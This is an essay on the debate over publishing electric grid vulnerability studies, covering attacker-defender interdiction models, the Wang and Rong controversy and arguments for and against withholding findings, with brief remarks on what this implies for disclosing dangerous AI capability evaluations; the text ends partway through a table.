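# Publishing infrastructure vulnerability studies, and what the debate implies for disclosing dangerous AI capabilities

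## What a grid vulnerability study contains

An electric grid vulnerability study identifies the parts of a power network that would do the most harm if they failed together. Utilities and governments use these studies to decide what to protect, but some could also help an attacker choose targets. Since 2001, researchers, regulators and journalists in the United States have argued over who should get to read them. Some favour open publication, which lets anyone see a finding, while others favour withholding, which keeps it inside the organisation that made it. The compromise is restricted sharing, in which only people with a recognised need see the finding, under conditions such as a nondisclosure agreement.

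AI developers now face a similar choice. They test whether a model could help someone break into computer networks or make a weapon, then have to decide how much of the result to publish. Whether the grid debate can guide them depends on how secrecy and publicity affected the grid, how alike the two kinds of findings are, and which kind of document people are debating. A "vulnerability study" can be a page of algebra or a list of named sites, and a publication rule that suits one may be bad for the other.

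### Substations, lines and load shedding

Power plants send out electricity at high voltage, which reduces losses over long distances. Transmission lines, the ones on tall towers, carry it to substations, where transformers, switches and protective equipment change the voltage and pass the power on. Smaller distribution lines then carry it to homes and businesses. *Electricity Delivery and its Environmental Impacts*, a public guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, describes these steps. *Energy Basics*, an explainer from the federal energy laboratory NREL, puts the US grid at more than 642,000 miles of high-voltage line and over 145 million customers.

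Power plants mostly have to generate electricity at the moment people use it. If a plant or a line fails and the grid operator cannot make up the shortfall, the operator sheds load, meaning it deliberately disconnects some customers to keep the rest of the system running. PJM's *Load Shed*, a fact sheet from a large US grid operator, describes this as a temporary, controlled interruption that can prevent a wider blackout. ISO New England's *What Are Controlled Power Outages?* says that New England's operator specifies what percentage of demand to cut, and each utility decides whom to disconnect, trying to spare places like hospitals. The alternative is an uncontrolled collapse, with damage that could take days or weeks to repair.

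Vulnerability studies mostly measure disruption by load shed, the megawatts (MW, millions of watts) of demand that go unserved after the operator has made the best use of the remaining equipment.

### The attacker-defender model

Engineers call this kind of analysis an interdiction study, after the military word for cutting an enemy's supply routes. It uses an attacker-defender model, in which the attacker first removes a limited number of components. The defender then runs whatever remains as well as possible, turning generators up or down, letting power take other routes, and shedding load only where nothing else works. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2006) concede in *Defending Critical Infrastructure* that "defender" is a misnomer, since this player operates the system rather than defending it.

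Brown and colleagues, who were operations researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in California, write the model in one line:

$$\max_{x \in X}\ \min_{y \in Y(x)}\ c\,y$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The vector *y* holds the operator's decisions, such as how much each generator produces and how much demand goes unmet, and *c* holds the cost of each, with a heavy penalty on unmet demand. The set *Y(x)* contains every way of running the grid that is still possible after attack *x*. The operator picks the cheapest, hence the "min". The attacker anticipates this and chooses the *x* that makes the cheapest option as expensive as possible, hence the "max". *X* is the set of attacks within the attacker's means, such as all those that remove at most four lines.

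For a power grid, *Y(x)* must satisfy physical constraints. Power into each junction must equal power out, and no line or generator can exceed its limit. The operator also cannot simply send power down a chosen line, because flows divide among the lines according to their electrical properties. Most studies use a simplified, linear version of these rules, which the industry regards as adequate for security analysis.

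The model also assumes that the attacker knows exactly how the operator will respond and will use that knowledge to do as much damage as possible. These are strong assumptions, but Brown and colleagues defend both as prudent. A real attacker who knows less or makes mistakes can only do less harm than the model predicts. The model therefore gives an upper limit on the damage for a given attack budget, without estimating how likely the attack is.

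In an invented example that models only line capacities, three lines of 60, 50 and 40 MW serve a town that needs 100 MW, and an attacker can remove two of them. Removing the 60 and 50 MW lines leaves 40 MW, so the town is short by 60 MW. Removing either of the other two pairs leaves it short by 50 or 40 MW. The worst loss is therefore 60 MW, and the solution to the max-min problem is the pair of lines that causes it, the 60 and 50 MW lines.

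### Adding a real defender

Knowing the worst attack does not settle what to protect. For that, Brown and colleagues put a third decision in front of the other two:

$$\min_{w \in W}\ \max_{x \in X(w)}\ \min_{y \in Y(x)}\ c\,y$$

Here *w* is a defence plan and *W* is the set of plans the budget allows. The defender hardens some components, the attacker sees which ones and chooses among the remaining possible attacks, *X(w)*, and the operator responds as before. In the simplest version, a hardened component cannot fail. In practice, hardening might mean building stronger walls around a substation, and guards or spare parts can provide some of the same benefit.

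Suppose the town in the example can afford to harden one line.

| Line hardened | Lines the attacker removes | Capacity left | Unserved demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 and 50 | 40 MW | 60 MW |
| The 60 MW line | 50 and 40 | 60 MW | 40 MW |
| The 50 MW line | 60 and 40 | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| The 40 MW line | 60 and 50 | 40 MW | 60 MW |

Hardening the 40 MW line (bottom row) achieves nothing, because the attacker would not have targeted it anyway. This is counterintuitive, since it is the only line still working after the worst attack and so looks like the most important one to protect.

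### What the models found

Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, brought the attacker-defender model to electric grids, and many later variants build on theirs. To help make grids less vulnerable, they studied how someone could attack one. They used two standard test networks from the IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers. These networks contain the usual equipment of a power grid but don't represent any actual place.

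The smaller network carries 2,850 MW of demand. For one fixed attack budget, the program found one plan that cut off 1,373 MW (48%) and another that cut off 1,258 MW (44%). The second plan did more harm overall because the damage took longer to repair. Salmeron and colleagues then searched for the worst plan over the whole repair period and found one that left 557,712 megawatt-hours of demand unserved. When they treated two of the sites in that plan as invulnerable, the worst plan the program found left 272,160 megawatt-hours unserved, a little under half as much. The hardest cases took about 200 seconds on a personal computer of the time.

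That search was a heuristic, a shortcut that finds damaging attacks but isn't guaranteed to find the worst one. The model also left out attacks on control systems, and the cascading failures that can spread through a grid immediately after the first damage.

Two years later, Brown and colleagues solved the three-level problem on the larger IEEE network, which has 69 lines and 48 buses (the junctions where lines, generators and customers meet). The attacker could cut four lines, the defender could harden eight, and each megawatt-hour of unserved demand cost $1,000. The best defence reduced the cost of the worst attack from $915,023 an hour with no defence to $421,028.

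They also tried a rule of thumb that a sensible planner might adopt, which is to harden everything the worst attack on the undefended grid would hit, then spend the rest of the budget as well as possible. The worst attack on that defence costs $538,192 an hour, almost 28% more than the worst attack on the best defence, which hardens only half of the lines that the original attack would remove. The rule does no harm in the three-line town, because hardening both the 60 and the 50 prevents any shortage. On a bigger network, the attacker can hit other lines instead, so a planner who concentrates on the original attack spends too much defending against it.

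The 28% comes from one hypothetical network with one pair of budgets, so it shouldn't be applied to other cases. Brown and colleagues suspect that the real penalty would be larger, because a planner who relies on rules of thumb would probably misspend the rest of the budget too. They also object more generally to priority lists, which add one asset at a time to those already chosen, because the best pair of assets to protect may not include the best single asset. For example, a town would keep its only bomb-disposal truck in the centre, but if it got a second, it would move both elsewhere.

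All of these results came from invented grids. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2009) analyzed a real one in *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids*. A reliability council, one of the regional bodies that oversee the dependability of the US grid, supplied data on about 5,000 buses, more than 500 generators and close to 70,000 MW of demand. A new algorithm completed the analysis in about an hour on a laptop. Earlier exact methods took up to three minutes on the 48-bus test network, and on a grid of a few thousand buses they ran out of memory before they could start.

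The new algorithm relies on an assumption that can fail. The 2009 paper gives a counterexample, although Salmeron and colleagues never saw the assumption fail in thousands of iterations. For attacks meant to cause the largest immediate outage, the program also did not prove that it had found the worst case, and the average gap was 6.5%. Those limitations are small. A bigger one was that nobody could yet solve the three-level problem, which includes the defender's choices, at that scale. A researcher with the data could compute a near-worst attack on a regional grid in an hour, but not the best defence against it. Salmeron and colleagues suggested that utilities draw up several affordable defence plans and use the attack model to compare them.

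In *Vulnerability-Based Optimal Grid Defense Strategies for Enhancing Cyber-Physical Energy System Resilience*, Tönges, Härtel and Braun (2025) compile a list of several hundred damaging attacks, then use a second program to choose the protections that block as many of them as possible, starting with the worst. Choosing the protections takes around a second on benchmark grids of up to 120 buses, but they have not tried the method on a real network. They consider the explicit list an advantage because operators accept a defence plan more readily when they can see the weaknesses behind it. This is probably true, and it makes deciding what to publish harder, because removing the attacks from a defence plan also makes the plan less persuasive.

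Researchers still openly publish work on the basic model. *A Decoupled Approach for Modeling N-k Interdiction with Induced Failures* (Chio, Sundar and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2004 framework to include the automatic shutdowns that follow the first failures. On public benchmark networks of up to 4,661 buses, its worst cases are considerably more damaging than those of the standard model and often involve different components. The older studies' "ceiling" on damage was therefore too low, at least on these networks, and a list of critical components can change substantially when the model's physics becomes more realistic.

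### Four layers of information

A complete study of a real grid combines four kinds of information:

- the general method, meaning the formulas and algorithms, which are the same for every network;
- the network data, such as which lines connect which substations, how much each can carry and how much power people use;
- the ranked list of real components, which is what comes out when someone applies the method to the data;
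- the state of the defences, including what the owner has already hardened, where the guards are and how quickly crews could replace damaged equipment.

In the example of the town, the method is the max-min formula and the data are the numbers 60, 50, 40 and 100. The list is "the 60 and the 50". The state of the defences is whether the utility has already hardened the 60 MW line, and this can matter more than anything else on the page. Suppose it has, and the attacker does not know. The attacker goes by the list, fails against the 60, removes the 50, and leaves the town with exactly the 100 MW it needs. An attacker who knew about the hardening would have removed the 50 and the 40 and left the town 40 MW short. (Brown and colleagues report a border-patrol exercise in which hidden defences had a large effect of this sort.)

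The list is less of a separate secret, because anyone with the method and the data can work it out. After 2009, this took an hour on a laptop. If the method is public, keeping the list secret protects a grid only to the extent that good data are hard to get, and Brown and colleagues believed the data were already available to everyone.

Researchers in this field do separate the layers. The Naval Postgraduate School's project page for the grid work, *The VEGA Project*, last updated in 2017, lists the journal articles openly, two of them with abstracts. Seven other entries are labeled "restricted access", and at least five of those, judging by their titles, are studies of real American power systems. The 2009 article is a borderline case because it uses real data but prints only the total demand unserved and the number of components removed of each type. It names neither the region nor any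 component. The restrictions are not entirely consistent, since a 2005 technical report is restricted but the 2003 and 2004 reports in the same series, on the same subject, are not.

The practice is older than the grid debate. *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems* (Schrijver, 2012) traces a standard problem of applied mathematics, finding the largest flow a network can carry, to a secret 1955 report. T. E. Harris and F. S. Ross wrote the report for the US Air Force on how to interdict the Soviet railway system. They modelled the railways as 44 nodes and 105 links and took the capacities from secret CIA reports. Ordinary journals published the general mathematics within a couple of years, along with the shortcut that Harris and Ross had used. The report, which contained the data and the answer, stayed secret until the Pentagon declassified it at Schrijver's request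 in May 1999. The method was therefore public for over forty years while the application was secret. This is good evidence that a method can be published separately from its application, but it doesn't show whether the secrecy prevented anything.

### The terms for AI findings

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful, or help someone do it. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) argued in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* that developers need such tests to make responsible decisions about training and releasing models. *FUSE* (2026) surveys the work that followed, from tests of hazardous knowledge to trials of models on realistic autonomous tasks. Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a given AI model or piece of information than with what was already available. Researchers can measure it with a controlled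 trial in which only one group has the model, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label, partly because the word presumes an improvement that the evidence does not always support. Uplift also applies to grid studies, since the harm in publishing one depends on how much it adds to the textbooks and maps an attacker could already get. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that system cards give separate scores, each with its statistical uncertainty, for people working alone, the model alone and the two together.

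## The case for open publication

The argument for publishing grid vulnerability studies has four premises. Capable attackers can already put the facts together, so secrecy mainly keeps those facts from everyone else. Good defences are hard to work out, so many people need access to the studies' methods. Owners who are reluctant to pay for protection are more likely to do so once the public knows about the danger. Publication also lets others show when a study is wrong.

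These premises come from different people, not all of whom would accept every one. The first two come mostly from the Naval Postgraduate School team, which restricts access to several of its own studies of real grids.

### What attackers can already find out

Brown and colleagues quote a captured al-Qaeda training manual's claim that open and legal use of public sources yields at least 80% of the information needed about an enemy. In their own experience, public sources "often" hold everything an attacker would need to plan a devastating attack.

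They base this on exercises with their students. The faculty invented a realistic scenario and assembled a "red team" of military officers to play the attacker. The officers gathered data only from public sources, built an attacker-defender model with the faculty's advice, and analysed the results. By 2006 the school's researchers and others had produced about 70 of these case studies, on subjects including power, railways, water systems and public events.

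This is better evidence than most people bring to the argument, because somebody tried it. But "often" is vague. Brown and colleagues don't say how many teams found everything they needed, how many got stuck, or how many worked on electric grids. They also don't report comparing any student model with the owner's data, so it's hard to know how well the plans would have worked. The students were trained officers who could ask the inventors of the method for help, which few attackers can do. And in one of the paper's three worked examples, an oil storage and pipeline network, the map came from phone calls and emails with analysts at an air force base. The capacity estimates did come from public sources, and Brown and colleagues thought they would be good enough for a terrorist organisation too.

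They advise anyone who owns a public website to appoint an independent red team to examine it as someone intending harm would. That advice only makes sense if taking information down still helps, so they don't conclude that everything may as well be public. The first premise therefore describes how things stood in 2006, and the owners of the information could partly change it.

### Why defenders need the method

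The second premise has better support. In the exercises, some attacks did more damage than the faculty would have predicted, and others did less. The most damaging attacks sometimes did not target the obvious components. The 28% penalty for a sensible-looking rule of thumb suggests that a utility relying on common sense will probably protect some of the wrong things.

The case for publication is weaker if the worst attacks are hard to find, because a published method then helps attackers find them, even though they already had the raw facts. Brown and colleagues supply a possible answer when they discuss why the attacker has the advantage. The defender has to protect a huge, dispersed set of targets, while the attacker only has to pick a few. Careful optimisation is therefore worth more to the defender, who leaves gaps by settling for a merely decent plan, than to the attacker, who can do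 harm without finding the worst possible attack.

This argument is fairly persuasive, but in 2009 the published tools could handle only the attacker's half of the problem, not the defender's, at the scale of a whole regional grid.

Nobody can say in advance who will improve the method, so sending it only to utilities instead of publishing it in journals could leave those people out. A distribution list from 2004 would hardly have included Chio and colleagues, who made the model more realistic in 2026.

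These arguments support publishing formulas and algorithms. They are a much weaker case for publishing a ranked list of real components, because a utility learns almost nothing about its own defences from a list of another utility's weak points.

### Pressure on owners

Companies built most critical infrastructure to be cost-effective, with little thought of a deliberate attack, and Brown and colleagues say these companies lack economic incentives to protect it better. They suggest subsidies, tax changes and regulation, or showing that protection pays for itself in some other way (spare transmission capacity, for example, might also create profitable trading opportunities), but they don't mention publicity.

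The legal scholar Laura Donohue makes the case for open publication in *Censoring Science Won't Make Us Any Safer*, written for the Washington Post in June 2005. The journal of the US National Academy of Sciences had suspended an article on how vulnerable the milk supply was to deliberate contamination. A federal health department had called the article a "road map for terrorists". Donohue argues that citizens are entitled to know when their milk, water, bridges and hospitals lack security precautions. She also argues that censoring the discussion reduces the pressure to act on both the government and private industry, which may be lobbying against expensive protections.

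Donohue gives a fuller version in a law review article of the same year, *Terrorist Speech and the Future of Free Expression*. She says that in many instances only public shaming gives government institutions a reason to improve physical security. Publicity also gets more people working on a weakness and lets citizens check how the state distributes its resources. She concedes that articles of this kind can be irresponsible and that they show a weak point to people who want to exploit it. But she expects any harm to come slowly, because attacks take time to plan and the planning may attract the police, while the state has more resources and can act quickly. She concludes that the law should not prohibit private people from publishing such things. Someone could agree with that and still think that a particular article should not have been published.

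Donohue doesn't describe any of the "many instances" of successful shaming, and her best example of the benefits of publishing doesn't involve shaming. Australian scientists who were trying to control mice accidentally made a virus that killed even vaccinated animals, and they published the result in February 2001. In November 2003, St. Louis University announced an effective defence against a similar and deadlier virus. Donohue is sure that this defence would have come later, or never, without the publication. She may be right, but her claim can't be tested. Scientists took up the problem because it interested them, and no reluctant owner had to be shamed into paying for the work.

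There is also evidence against her. Boyd (2011), in *Protecting Sensitive Information*, points to weaknesses in the licensing of radioactive materials that government auditors publicised in 2003 and found uncorrected four years later. The second exposure forced the regulator to suspend the programme, but anyone could read about the weaknesses during the four years before that.

Donohue would not publish everything. She accepts that the arguments for nuclear secrecy after 1945 were strong. The science was difficult, it had few uses outside weapons, the United States could hold a monopoly for a while, and the public would have gained little from reading it. She thinks microbiology does not meet those conditions, and neither does the mathematics of interdiction studies. Grid operators may solve the same kind of power-flow model thousands of times a day, according to Brown and colleagues, and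 no government could keep it to itself. A ranked list of one region's critical substations is closer to the nuclear case. It has few uses other than protecting or attacking them, and the owner may be one of very few people who can draw it up accurately. Critics can shame the owner without the list by reporting that a utility has left its most important sites unprotected, without naming them.

### The Wang and Rong affair

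The best-known test of the fourth premise began with a paper by a graduate student and his professor at Dalian University of Technology in China. *Cascade-Based Attack Vulnerability on the U.S. Power Grid* (Wang and Rong, 2009) studied how a failure in one part of the grid might spread to the rest. The journal *Safety Science* accepted the paper eleven weeks after submission and put it online in March 2009.

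Their model is topological, meaning that it treats the grid as a pattern of points and links. Each point, or node, carries a "load". When a node fails, its load moves to its neighbours, which may then fail as well. Wang and Rong defined the load of node *j* as

$$L_j = \Big[k_j \sum_{m \in \Gamma_j} k_m\Big]^{\alpha}$$

where *k* is the number of links a node has, Γ is the set of its neighbours, and α is a number the researcher can adjust. Take a substation with three links, whose neighbours have two, two and four. Its load is 3 × 8, or 24, raised to the power α. There is no electricity anywhere in this formula. A substation that feeds a city and one that feeds a village get the same load if the lines around them form the same pattern.

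When Wang and Rong set the parameter α below 0.7 in their simulation, removing the nodes with the lowest loads did more harm than removing those with the highest, which they called counterintuitive. The difference almost vanished at 0.7, so the result depended on their choice of α.

A year later, on March 10, 2010, the paper came up at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on internet censorship and the recent hacking of Google. Larry Wortzel, a former Army intelligence officer who sat on a federal commission on China, was one of the witnesses. According to the House transcript, Wortzel did not mention the paper in his spoken statement. Representative Ed Royce of California had found it in the written testimony, and described it as a paper on how to attack a small subnetwork and bring down the entire West Coast grid. Royce then asked whether the government had been wise to lower China's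 priority as an intelligence target. Neither man asked whether the paper's result was correct.

The New York Times then covered the story. The Benton Institute's *Academic Paper in China Sets Off Alarms in US*, a summary of the newspaper's report, quotes Wortzel as warning of a cascading failure "of the entire U.S.", a much larger area than the West Coast. When the newspaper telephoned Wang, he was surprised to learn that he had been described to Congress as a potential cyberwarrior. He said he had been looking for weaknesses in order to make grids more stable. The paper's abstract mentions the control and defence of cascading failures, though researchers routinely add sentences like that.

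Wortzel replied that the researchers' intention hardly mattered. In the excerpt that China Digital Times published, he says the vulnerability is now "out there all over China for anybody to take advantage of". Network scientists disagreed with him.

Wortzel was right, at least in principle, that a working attack plan is dangerous whatever its author intends. But there were already reasons to doubt that this one would work. In 2004, other researchers drew the opposite conclusion from similar data. In 2006, Brown and colleagues warned that counting connections gives sensible defence plans only for very simple systems, or against an attacker who also counts connections.

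The detailed test came from Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability*. A first version dates from February 2010, so they had started before the alarm in Congress. They used 41 networks: a standard test case with 300 buses, and 40 areas of the eastern US grid with between 336 and 1,473 nodes each. In every network they removed up to ten nodes, choosing them in five different ways:

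- at random;
- those with the most links;
- those carrying the most power;
- those carrying the least power;
- those lying on the largest number of shortest paths between other nodes.

They then measured the damage in three ways. The two topological measures were the average distance between nodes and "connectivity loss", the share of generators that an average node can no longer reach. The third was the size of the blackout in a simulation based on simplified physics of electricity. Power that loses its usual route may shift to lines far from the original failure, and any overloaded lines then go out of service too. If part of the grid is cut off and its generators can't adjust, the simulation shuts down generators or disconnects customers until supply and demand match.

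Removing the ten nodes that carried the most power caused an average blackout of 72%, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least power. The 2009 paper would lead a reader to expect the reverse.

The topological measures followed the general trends but predicted individual cases poorly. Across all simulations, the correlation between connectivity loss and blackout size was 0.477, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss below 10% produced very large blackouts. Which way of choosing nodes appeared most damaging also depended on which of the three measures was used.

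Hines and colleagues did not replicate Wang and Rong's study exactly. They measured the power through a node rather than Wang and Rong's load, and they studied the eastern grid, while Royce had been worried about the western one. They also acknowledge that their simulation was simplified. Still, they gave good reason to reject the practical claim that the least important-looking sites are the dangerous ones. Blumsack called it "a bunch of hooey" in Joshua Brown's *Bringing down the electric grid* (2010), a University of Vermont news release. Hines worried that a government that believed the earlier result might spend money on walls around the substations that mattered least.

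So the fourth premise held, but the correction was slow. It appeared in a journal in September 2010, eighteen months after the original paper and six months after the hearing. It also left open the wider question of whether simple network measures can stand in for the physics. *Topological Performance Measures as Surrogates for Physical Flow Models* (2013) cites both papers and examines that question.

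The affair also casts doubt on the first premise, that public sources often hold everything an attacker needs. Hines and colleagues got their grid data from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), not from public websites. FERC regulates the high-voltage grid and releases sensitive material to approved applicants under its rules on critical energy infrastructure information (CEII). Hines said afterwards that it takes "an incredible amount of information" to work out how to make the grid fail. Perhaps the two sides have different attacks in mind. Blumsack conceded that someone could certainly disrupt the grid, because much of the equipment stands in the open, but thought that blacking out half the country would be much harder than some earlier models implied. Public sources may well be enough for a damaging local attack but not for a planned national cascade.

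### When the finding is right

The affair ended well partly because Wang and Rong were wrong. If Hines and colleagues had confirmed the result, they would have made the original paper more useful to an attacker, and no journal could have undone that. Open criticism discredits false findings, but it also makes true ones more credible. Discrediting a false finding can even help an attacker who had believed it. In this case that hardly mattered, since most people would have guessed that the busiest substations were the important ones.

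Supporters of publication can reply that a true finding describes a weakness that exists whether or not anyone writes about it. If nobody publishes it, the weakness remains and a capable attacker may find it anyway. Publishing at least alerts the owner and any others with the same problem. The outcome then depends on who acts first, and Donohue expects it will usually be the state.

Open publication looks like a good bet when the repair is quick and the attacker could have found the weakness without help. Neither condition can be assumed for a list of critical substations. Brown and colleagues say that hardening infrastructure can be expensive. An owner who needs years to pay for it will remain vulnerable to anyone who can attack within months. If the list also came from data that FERC gives only to approved applicants, publishing it gives attackers information that was hard to get.

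Hines and colleagues avoided this problem. They deleted the locations from their data, then published the method, the average results and the case against the 2009 paper. Anyone can check their reasoning, but checking the numbers for the eastern grid requires applying to FERC for the data.

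## The case for withholding

Hines and colleagues withheld some information themselves by deleting the locations from their grid data. Dallas Boyd, who worked as a national security analyst for a US government contractor, would like many more people to withhold information. His 2011 article extends well beyond power grids, to any unclassified information that might be useful to terrorists and that they would find much harder, or impossible, to assemble themselves. That definition takes uplift into account, since it excludes whatever an attacker could easily look up.

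Boyd argues that terrorists read what their enemies publish, and that a published study can save them the work of thinking up and planning an attack. Harmless facts may become dangerous when someone collects them in one place. Many disclosures also lead to no repairs, so the public bears the risk without any benefit.

### What publication saves an attacker

Boyd quotes the same al-Qaeda manual that Brown and colleagues quoted when they concluded that defenders should assume a well-informed attacker, but he concludes that people should publish less.

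He has better evidence than the manual to show that adversaries read open publications. In 2010 an al-Qaeda affiliate cited a US government audit of cargo inspections in its published account of trying to attack two cargo aircraft. An older example is the Smyth Report, the official history of the American atomic bomb project, which the government published in August 1945 after deciding that it revealed nothing vital. The historian Michael Gordin considers it perhaps the most important single American source for the Soviet bomb. Soviet institutes received 30,000 translated copies. Gordin says that without it the Soviets would have had to write their own guidebook.

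People who publish attack scenarios usually reply that terrorists can think of anything their opponents can. Boyd answers with a captured memo from 1999, in which the al-Qaeda leader Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group became aware of chemical and biological weapons only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly warning how easy they were to make. This is the best evidence in Boyd's article because it comes from al-Qaeda itself. But the memo concerns a whole class of weapons, and it records interest rather than an attack. An attacker doesn't need a journal article to learn that a power grid is a possible target, but a grid study could save them the work of finding out which components matter.

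Publication can also make information that was already available more credible. Boyd points out that a would-be bomber can't tell which of the many designs online would work, and may not be able to test one without getting caught, so a reputable publisher's endorsement is useful in itself. In 1975 a British newspaper reported that the patent office had allowed publication of a nerve agent's once-secret formula. The formula had been public in several countries for years, but a patent agent said that no amateur could have found the document without the newspaper's help. Another scholar, Geoffrey Forden, believes the story set off Iraq's nerve gas programme. A federal regulator's list of critical substations would carry a similar endorsement.

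### When public facts add up

A document can be sensitive because of aggregation, even if every fact in it is public. Boyd's main example is the Nth Country experiment, which began in the spring of 1964 at the American weapons laboratory now called Lawrence Livermore. To find out whether a country with no access to secrets could design an atomic bomb, the laboratory asked two physicists who had just finished their PhDs to design one.

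According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified US records, the physicists could use the open literature and the laboratory's computers but had to avoid anything classified. They communicated with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left in 1966. The work took about three years, rather than the one the laboratory had expected, and produced a design that officials considered workable.

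Either side of the argument can use this result. A supporter of openness can argue that secrecy failed because a few newcomers got around it by reading, while Boyd can argue that a published summary would save an attacker three years of skilled work. That saving matters more if the attacker could not have done the work alone, and most could not. When asked whether any three physicists would have succeeded, James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, suggested not. These three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. Nobody built the device, either, and getting the nuclear material remains the biggest obstacle to a bomb.

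The government's handling of the report is better evidence for aggregation than the experiment is. The Energy Department partly declassified the report in 1995 but withheld the whole bibliography of unclassified publications that the physicists had read (Burr, 2003, *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*). The department was still withholding it in 2025. Anyone may read the publications on that list, but the list would reveal which ones, out of a huge literature, some very able people found useful. A ranked list of substations would reveal the same kind of information, because anyone can see a substation from the road but few people know which ones matter most.

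The physicists also knew that a bomb could be built, which was a large advantage over the scientists who built the first one. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project, testified in 1945 that this had been the big secret, and that the world's scientists learned more from it than they could have from anything else. Disclosing that something is possible can therefore save an adversary work, even if every detail is withheld.

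### The dissertation and the milk paper

In 2003 Sean Gorman, a doctoral student at George Mason University in Virginia, was mapping the fibre-optic cables that connect American businesses and using formulas to look for the critical links. George Mason University (2003) said in a press release that Gorman and his adviser, Laurie Schintler, had combined public information with data bought from companies, although Boyd describes the map as a product of public information alone.

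In the Washington Post, Blumenfeld (2003) described the reaction to Gorman's dissertation. An official at the Department of Homeland Security called the project "a cookbook" for exploiting the country's vulnerabilities. Richard Clarke, until recently the White House's head of cyberterrorism policy, thought Gorman should collect his grade and burn the dissertation. Executives from financial firms suggested the researchers should not leave the building with their laptop. The university decided Gorman would publish only the most general parts of the work. He worried this would ruin his career, because academics get hired for what they can talk about.

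Schintler said that a series of meetings with officials had produced guidelines on what to publish, and that she and Gorman had cared more about the models than the data. Rappaport writes in *On the Map*, a profile for the university, that Gorman told Homeland Security he could publish the dissertation and put the more sensitive material in a separate report. That split resembles the one at the Naval Postgraduate School, which publishes its methods and restricts its studies of real grids, so "suppressed" would be too strong a word for what happened to his research. Gorman received his PhD in 2004. Two years later he co-founded a mapping company, and Homeland Security became one of its main clients.

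Gorman's university had reasons to please the government, though nobody ordered him to keep quiet. The official who called the work a cookbook was also trying to help Gorman's research centre get federal money. Kathleen Sullivan, then dean of Stanford Law School, told Blumenfeld that the government uses research funding as a "carrot" to discourage speech it could not constitutionally forbid.

Two years later, the federal health department unsuccessfully made a similar request about the milk supply article that Donohue defended, by Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford. The Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences had planned to publish the article on 25 May 2005. Check (2005) reported in *Bioterror paper gets online* that the journal published it about a month later with no substantive changes, and that the department still disagreed.

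Bruce Alberts, the academy's president, defended the decision in an editorial that Reason's *Bioterrorism* quotes at length. He said that a simple Google search would turn up everything in the article that could help a terrorist. Boyd calls this a "familiar, yet spurious, defense", because part of a terrorist's work is thinking of the attack, and because gathering public information in one place can itself help. Alberts argued more convincingly that if only contractors do such analyses, in secret, the government may badly overestimate or underestimate a danger, and nobody outside will be able to correct it.

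A published paper may have contained an error because the evidence against it was secret. The Institute of Medicine's *Bioterrorism and the Food Supply* (2006) includes a reply from Clay Detlefsen of the International Dairy Foods Association. He says that Wein and Liu's paper based a key assumption on research into other foods, and that studies using milk itself contradicted it. Those studies weren't publicly available. Keeping them secret made it more likely that outsiders would misjudge the danger and alarm people.

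Detlefsen's account does help Boyd in another way. He says that federal regulators had raised this danger with the dairy industry in 2002, and that companies had been improving their security ever since without telling the public. Wein told Check that he had seen no change in the industry's attitude to security. Both men may have been sincere, since Wein, as an outsider, could not see work that companies kept private. But readers have to take Detlefsen's word for the improvements, and he had a commercial interest in discretion. One of the harms he saw in publication was that frightened customers would stop buying milk.

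Officials described the two pieces of research in almost the same words, as a "cookbook" and a "road map". Gorman had mapped real cables, while Wein and Liu had modelled a hypothetical attack, which is a sensible reason to treat the research differently. But who decided probably mattered at least as much. Gorman's university wanted a good relationship with Homeland Security, and Alberts believed that open criticism makes research more reliable. Elisa Harris, a security analyst at the University of Maryland, told Check that journals and scientists needed real guidelines for such decisions.

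### Weaknesses that nobody repairs

Boyd disputes Donohue's claim that publicity makes owners act, mainly by citing the four-year delay in fixing the licensing of radioactive materials. He also complains that auditors have published gaps in the detection of smuggled nuclear material when the government had little prospect of closing them soon.

This is thin evidence that exposure fails "in many cases", as he puts it, since publicity did eventually work in the licensing case.

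Boyd suggests that journalists ask whether anyone can repair a weakness in time, and whether they could alert the government some other way. He approves of how ABC News handled its 2005 investigation of research reactors at 25 universities, which found lax security. Its team told the universities and the government six weeks before the broadcast. Guards and locks can be improved in that time, but a substation that will take years to harden fails Boyd's test no matter how early the reporter gives warning. FERC made a similar objection to press reports about the grid in 2014.

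### Hiding a defence

So far the thing to hide has been a weakness. Hiding a defence works differently, and the evidence for it is stronger.

The border-patrol study by Brown and colleagues puts some numbers on the difference. An infiltrator chooses a route made up of several segments, and *q* is the chance of crossing segment *k* unseen. If the chances of detection on each segment are independent, the chance of completing the route *r* unseen is the product of all its *q* values. The defender chooses a set of security measures *x* to make the infiltrator's best route as bad as possible:

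$$\min_{x}\ \max_{r}\ \prod_{k \in r} q_k(x)$$

With no new measures, the chance of detection was 0.04. Brown and colleagues then added a checkpoint, an observation post, two road patrols, a helicopter and sensors, all visible to the infiltrator. The chance rose to only 0.07, because the infiltrator could choose a route that avoided most of them. A second visible checkpoint raised it to 0.11. But one hidden sensor field and two surprise roadblocks, placed on the route the infiltrator would otherwise have thought safest, raised it to 0.6.

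Brown and colleagues warn that the absolute figures are of questionable value and only the comparison is plausible. They also expect the infiltrator to "eventually catch on to the ruse", because the two sides will play this game many times.

To illustrate what would remain after that, suppose there are two routes, each with a 0.1 chance of detection. The defender has one roadblock, which raises the chance to 0.6 on whichever route it blocks.

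| What the infiltrator knows | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| Where the roadblock is | 0.1 |
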